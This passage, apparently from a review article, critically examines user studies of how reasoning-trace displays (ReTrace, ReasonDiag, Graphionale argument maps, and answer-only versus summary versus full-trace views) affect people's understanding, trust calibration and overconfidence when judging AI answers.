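Other user studies measured what people understood, how they felt about a display, and whether they accepted the model's answer. Felder and colleagues compared ReTrace's two layouts with raw text, Chen and colleagues interviewed people who had tried ReasonDiag, and Wang and colleagues compared Graphionale's argument maps with text. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared people who saw a model's reasoning as text with people who saw only its answer, which shows how seeing reasoning affects people when there is no tree or graph.

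None of these studies reports how often people named the faulty step.

| Study | People | Tested | Only rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felder and colleagues | 18 | Grasp of the trace's strategy and structure, judgment of the answer, time | Ease, workload, confidence, usefulness |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | Nothing with a published score | Help with locating and diagnosing errors, clarity, ease of use |
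| Wang and colleagues | 204 | Final decisions when the AI was right and when it was wrong, time | Satisfaction, workload, understanding, trust |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 | Problems solved, accuracy of people's estimates of their own score | Trust, appeal, workload, usability |

### ReTrace and the structure of a trace

Felder and colleagues recruited 18 people through a university mailing list, 11 of them from computer science or engineering. Each person read three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as raw text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline. The problems were the question about the 1410 truce, an arithmetic problem about hair clips sold over two months, and a logic puzzle about four houses. Participants answered nine questions about each trace, with no time limit.

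The table gives medians, except where it counts people.

| | Raw text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of verification (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
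| Confidence in that judgment (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Ease (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The largest gap is in readers' estimates of how much of the trace the model spent on verification. This is also the only comprehension result the researchers describe as significant, and only for the blocks. But both layouts displayed the percentage. Verification made up 65.3% of the steps in the clips trace and 88.3% in the truce trace, so a reader who copied either number and rounded it down would be wrong by exactly 0.3 points. The test shows that people can read a number off a chart, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding the reasoning.

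Two researchers graded the readers' summaries without knowing which display each reader had used, which is good practice. But the summaries raise a similar problem, because a reader could get a decent grade by paraphrasing ReTrace's own phase summaries.

Finding the step where the model became confident is the task most like finding a fault, because the reader has to pick out one place in the trace. Readers did slightly better with the blocks than with raw text, and worse with the timeline. Even the largest gap, between the blocks and the timeline, could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.18 on Fisher's test, treating the answers as independent). Four people using the layouts chose a much earlier step than the researchers had in mind, inside the initial solution. Their answer is defensible because, as one participant pointed out, the model had already solved all three problems by the end of that phase.

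The paper mentions no fault in any of the three traces, and readers weren't asked to look for one. The closest question was whether any steps were unnecessary or redundant. Fifteen people said yes with raw text and 14 with each of the layouts. When Felder and colleagues write that the displays reveal flaws, they mean loops and repeated checks, which waste the reader's time but aren't necessarily mistakes.

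Judging the final answer was too easy to reveal differences between the displays. In one question, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and participants could add 48 and 24 without reading the trace. The researchers attribute the high scores to easy questions. They also argue that such displays calibrate trust, but a study needs wrong answers to test this. All three answers were probably right, in which case someone who trusted everything would have scored 100%.

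Participants rated ReTrace's layouts more useful than raw text, with medians of 8 and 4 out of 10, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the layouts. Workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with raw text, and the timeline felt significantly easier. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Participants took about the same time with every display, however. Felder and colleagues suggest that they were still exploring a new interface, or that clicking used up the time they saved on reading.

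Readers also rated their own success significantly higher with the blocks than with raw text. The higher ratings may be partly justified, since readers did better on some questions, but their judgments of the model's answer were no more accurate. Some readers became more doubtful when they saw from the structure how often the model rechecked itself, while most of the others said that understanding the process made them more confident.

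### ReasonDiag's ratings

Chen and colleagues gave 16 participants, all from one university, two faulty traces, one for the 97-step subtraction puzzle and one for the question about the 1977 Yankees. For each trace, participants had to judge whether the solution was correct, locate the errors and explain them. They then rated the system on a seven-point scale.

The average ratings were 6.25 for locating errors, 6.06 for diagnosing them and 6.00 for judging correctness. Clarity of error propagation averaged 5.44, and its ratings varied more (standard deviation 1.26). The paper concludes that ReasonDiag helps people pinpoint faulty steps "compared to reading plain texts alone".

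The study can't support that comparison because none of its participants used plain text. The 16 participants each examined two traces, making 32 attempts to find the errors, and even a simple count of the successful attempts would have been more informative than the ratings.

Participants also saw the automatic checker's red marks from the start, and most such marks are false alarms. Someone who clicks on a red circle, reads the explanation and accepts it will feel that they have located an error, whether or not the step is wrong. The rating of 6.25 therefore doesn't show whether participants found real errors. Both traces contained errors, so the study also couldn't show whether the marks lead people to reject sound reasoning. Participants gave their ratings during a session of about 50 minutes with the research team, which may have made them generous.

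The interviews are more useful than the averages. When a step contained a false claim and the system showed evidence against it, participants could diagnose the problem immediately. Subtle logical errors took longer to diagnose and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. One participant, who gave a lower rating for finding causes, said that finding them still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Others wanted the system to distinguish steps that lack evidence from steps that the evidence contradicts.

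ReasonDiag may well reduce the time people spend searching, but they still have the harder job of deciding whether a marked step is really wrong.

### Argument maps when the AI is wrong

The Graphionale experiment is a better test of whether people notice bad reasoning, because the AI was wrong in a third of the trials. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 204 people recruited online to see either maps or text, and to solve either verbal or visual puzzles. The verbal puzzles included working out the order of seven objects, and the visual puzzles involved completing a grid of patterns. The text contained the same statements as the map and had headings and bullet points, so it was a reasonably strong baseline.

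Each person did 15 puzzles, 5 easy and 10 hard. They gave an initial answer, read the AI's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on one easy puzzle and four hard ones. The researchers measured trust calibration in four ways:

over-trust = wrong AI answers that people followed / all wrong AI answers

under-trust = correct AI answers that people rejected / all correct AI answers

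error correction = wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right answer / all wrong AI answers

appropriate trust = (correct AI answers accepted + wrong AI answers rejected) / all AI answers

If rejecting an answer counts as calling it faulty, over-trust is the share of faulty answers that people miss, and under-trust is their false-alarm rate. All four measures use only the final answer, so someone who solved a puzzle alone and ignored the AI would get a perfect score for error correction.

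The table shows how much higher or lower each measure was with maps than with text, in percentage points. A dash means the paper lists no significant or near-significant difference.

| | Verbal, all puzzles | Verbal, hard puzzles | Visual, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 (*p* = 0.033) | −19.9 (*p* = 0.002) | – |
| Under-trust | – | – | +18.6 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Error correction | +12.7 (*p* = 0.040) | +18.2 (*p* = 0.002) | −23.3 (*p* < 0.001) |
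| Appropriate trust | – | +5.7 (*p* = 0.064) | −16.5 (*p* < 0.001) |

On hard verbal puzzles, the 19.9-point fall in over-trust means that map readers followed, on average, about 0.8 fewer of the four wrong answers. Error correction rose almost as much, so people mostly replaced the wrong answers with right ones. This suggests that the maps did not simply make people suspicious of everything.

The figures also imply a small rise in under-trust. The AI was wrong on four of the ten hard puzzles, so

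change in appropriate trust = 0.4 × 19.9 − 0.6 × change in under-trust

Appropriate trust changed by 5.7 points, so under-trust must have risen by about 4 points. Map readers rejected slightly more correct answers, but far fewer of them followed wrong ones, which looks more like better judgment than general suspicion.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the maps helped only on hard verbal puzzles. This is plausible, since an easy puzzle needs little support, but the evidence is weak. Only one easy puzzle had a wrong AI answer, so each person's over-trust on easy puzzles was measured from a single decision. The direct test of whether difficulty changed the format's effect on appropriate trust fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.068).

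The study also included only four hard verbal puzzles with wrong answers, and its statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between puzzles. If one or two of the maps made an error especially obvious, the benefit might not carry over to other puzzles.

Participants rated four statements about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On verbal puzzles, maps reduced over-trust by 19.5 points among people with high scores (*p* = 0.024) but made no reliable difference among the rest. The researchers infer that a map helps only people willing to work through it.

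That may be right, but across both kinds of puzzle, maps also increased under-trust more in people with high need-for-cognition scores. Need for cognition did not significantly change the effect of maps on appropriate trust or error correction. Maps may have made high scorers more sceptical without making them much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

With verbal puzzles, people who used maps gave lower ratings than people who read text. On seven-point scales, they rated satisfaction 0.76 lower, usability 0.72 lower and how much they had learned 0.82 lower, and they rated workload 0.53 higher. With visual puzzles, map readers made worse decisions than text readers but rated satisfaction 0.74 higher, helpfulness 0.68 higher and engagement 0.99 higher. They also rated workload 0.94 higher.

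Each group gave nine ratings, and only the last of these differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The reversal in satisfaction is more convincing than either of the two differences behind it. Those differences are 1.5 points apart, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives *p* ≈ 0.001 for a gap of that size.

The more useful maps may have been less popular because readers partly blamed the display for the mistakes it exposed. One participant commented, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." About 23% of map readers with verbal puzzles based their confidence in the design on whether the AI was right, compared with 6% of those with visual puzzles.

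### Why the maps failed on visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the map suits verbal puzzles better than visual ones. A verbal puzzle consists of statements that follow from one another, and a map shows those links directly. A visual puzzle depends on shapes and shades, which the map turns into words, so the reader has to keep the picture in mind while reading an abstract diagram.

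An earlier check of the AI's reasoning supports this. Two people examined 60 maps that argued for wrong answers. In half of them, the AI drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, most commonly in verbal puzzles. In 43%, the evidence was false, especially in visual puzzles. A map shows a bad inference as a line between two boxes, which a reader can examine, but the reader has to look at the picture to catch a false description of it. Some maps for correct answers also described visual details too subtle to verify, which could have led people to reject them.

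The researchers also suggest that the maps gave readers a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning look credible. As evidence, they note that map readers spent less time on each visual puzzle than text readers (28.2 seconds against 36.7).

This explanation fits the results less well. If the maps had made bad reasoning more persuasive, over-trust should have risen, but the paper lists no significant change. Instead, under-trust rose, as people rejected more of the AI's correct answers. The paper also lists no significant difference in how well people said they understood the reasoning or how much they trusted it. The shorter times could mean that people found the map hard to use and stopped trying, which would also explain the higher workload. They may have enjoyed the map's novelty without getting much from it.

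### Answer only, summary or full trace

Fernandes and colleagues tested the effect of showing people reasoning as ordinary text. They randomly assigned 559 people in the United States to one of three chat interfaces and gave them ten logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult the AI at least once on every question before answering.

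- **Answer only:** GPT-5 gave its answer with no reasoning.
- **Summary:** GPT-5 gave a short summary of its reasoning together with the answer.
- **Full trace:** gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, showed its whole trace. The final answer stayed hidden until the participant pressed a button.

Both models got five of the ten questions right.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
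| Questions the participant got right | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participant's estimate of that number | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries significantly raised trust and appeal (how interesting, exciting and novel the experience was), but made no difference to the number of questions people got right. The researchers had predicted that seeing reasoning would improve scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance, but neither prediction held.

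Trust rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, even though the model was the same and its answers were equally good. People who saw a summary or a full trace rated their confidence in the model's answers at about 77 out of 100, although the models were right half the time.

People who saw full traces answered significantly fewer questions correctly than either of the other groups. The trace itself may not be the cause, because this group also used a different model and had to press a button to see the model's answer. The two models were equally accurate on these questions, but one model's arguments for its wrong answers may have been more persuasive than the other's.

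Some people copied the AI, which would pull their scores towards the models' five out of ten. In written comments, 35.3% of the full-trace group described relying mainly on the model for answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. This difference explains only a little of the 0.65-point gap between the groups' average scores. If these people all scored 5, the rest of the summary group must have averaged about 6.5, and moving another 8% of the group from 6.5 to 5 would lower its average by only 0.12.

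About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace burdensome. One participant asked the model to "dumb it down", and others asked for something shorter, which in effect put them in a summary condition.

All three groups overestimated their scores, even though the researchers had offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate. Each group guessed about eight out of ten. The full-trace group overestimated the most because it got fewer questions right than the others.

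Participants also rated their confidence after each question. Fernandes and colleagues scored these ratings with the Brier score, which treats confidence as a forecast:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the average squared difference between confidence, which runs from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Leaving the slider at 0.5 every time would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than this on average, scoring 0.289 with answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces.

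Confidence ratings tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher rating about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The three groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The AI was wrong on half of the test questions, though the paper describes these as "a small number". Someone who had found such models reliable elsewhere might reasonably have expected a score of eight. If the AI had been right on nine questions out of ten, the same estimate would have seemed low. The choice of questions affects all three groups, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

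People who said they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (correlation 0.18). Relying on these self-reports would have meant rating the more overconfident people as better at monitoring their own thinking.

### Is ease of reading mistaken for understanding?

Fernandes and colleagues explain their results through processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A well-written explanation reads smoothly, so the reader feels that the problem makes sense and takes this feeling as a sign of having solved it. They cite earlier research that found fluent explanations can raise people's sense of understanding without improving their comprehension. Some participants' comments also fit this explanation. For example, one person in the full-trace group felt guided through each problem and more certain of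 choosing correctly.

To test the idea, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Seeing a summary raised appeal by 0.45 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of appeal went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation, after accounting for trust. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

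That is about 0.14 of a question on a ten-question test. The figure for full traces was almost identical. The path through appeal was statistically significant, unlike the path through trust.

This effect is small, and its causal direction is uncertain. Participants rated appeal after finishing all ten questions and estimating their scores, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the experience more for that reason.

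Appeal is also a poor measure of fluency. The questionnaire had a separate scale for clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which is much closer to what the theory is about, but the mediation model did not include it. Summaries did not score significantly higher on that scale than answers alone, and general usability and workload didn't differ either. The mediation analysis shows that people who found the chatbot more interesting tended to overestimate themselves more, which isn't evidence that they found the reasoning easier to read.

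Raw traces may not be easy to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated traces from DeepSeek-R1 the least comprehensible of several kinds of reasoning, and the most mentally demanding and frustrating. They found summaries of those traces easier to understand. In the LSAT experiment, the overestimate was larger with full traces than with summaries, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.056). If ease of reading were the main cause of overconfidence, summaries should have produced more of it.

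Difficulty by itself evidently doesn't make people more careful. In the Graphionale experiment, people found the map harder than text in both the verbal and visual halves, by a wider margin in the visual half. In the verbal half, they liked the map less and followed fewer wrong answers, perhaps because the extra effort kept them from agreeing too readily. Taken alone, that result would fit the fluency account, but in the visual half the map led to worse decisions.

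Being able to check the reasoning on the screen seems to matter more than how easy the display is to read, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The verbal maps let readers check whether one statement followed from another. Zhou's iGraph let them check calculations, and it was also the best liked display in its group. The visual maps described details that readers had to verify somewhere else. A summary in the LSAT experiment gave people a reason to believe the answer, but it may have left out what they needed to reject it. This account also explains why extra effort helped with one kind of puzzle and not the other. It is still a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing different tasks and displays after the fact.

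Fluency could still affect readers' confidence. A direct test would keep the reasoning and display the same but vary how smoothly the text reads, for instance by adding or removing the hesitations and repetition typical of a raw trace. Half of the traces would contain a fault that readers could find without outside knowledge. If the smoother version made readers more confident but no better at finding the fault, that would give the fluency explanation the support it currently lacks.
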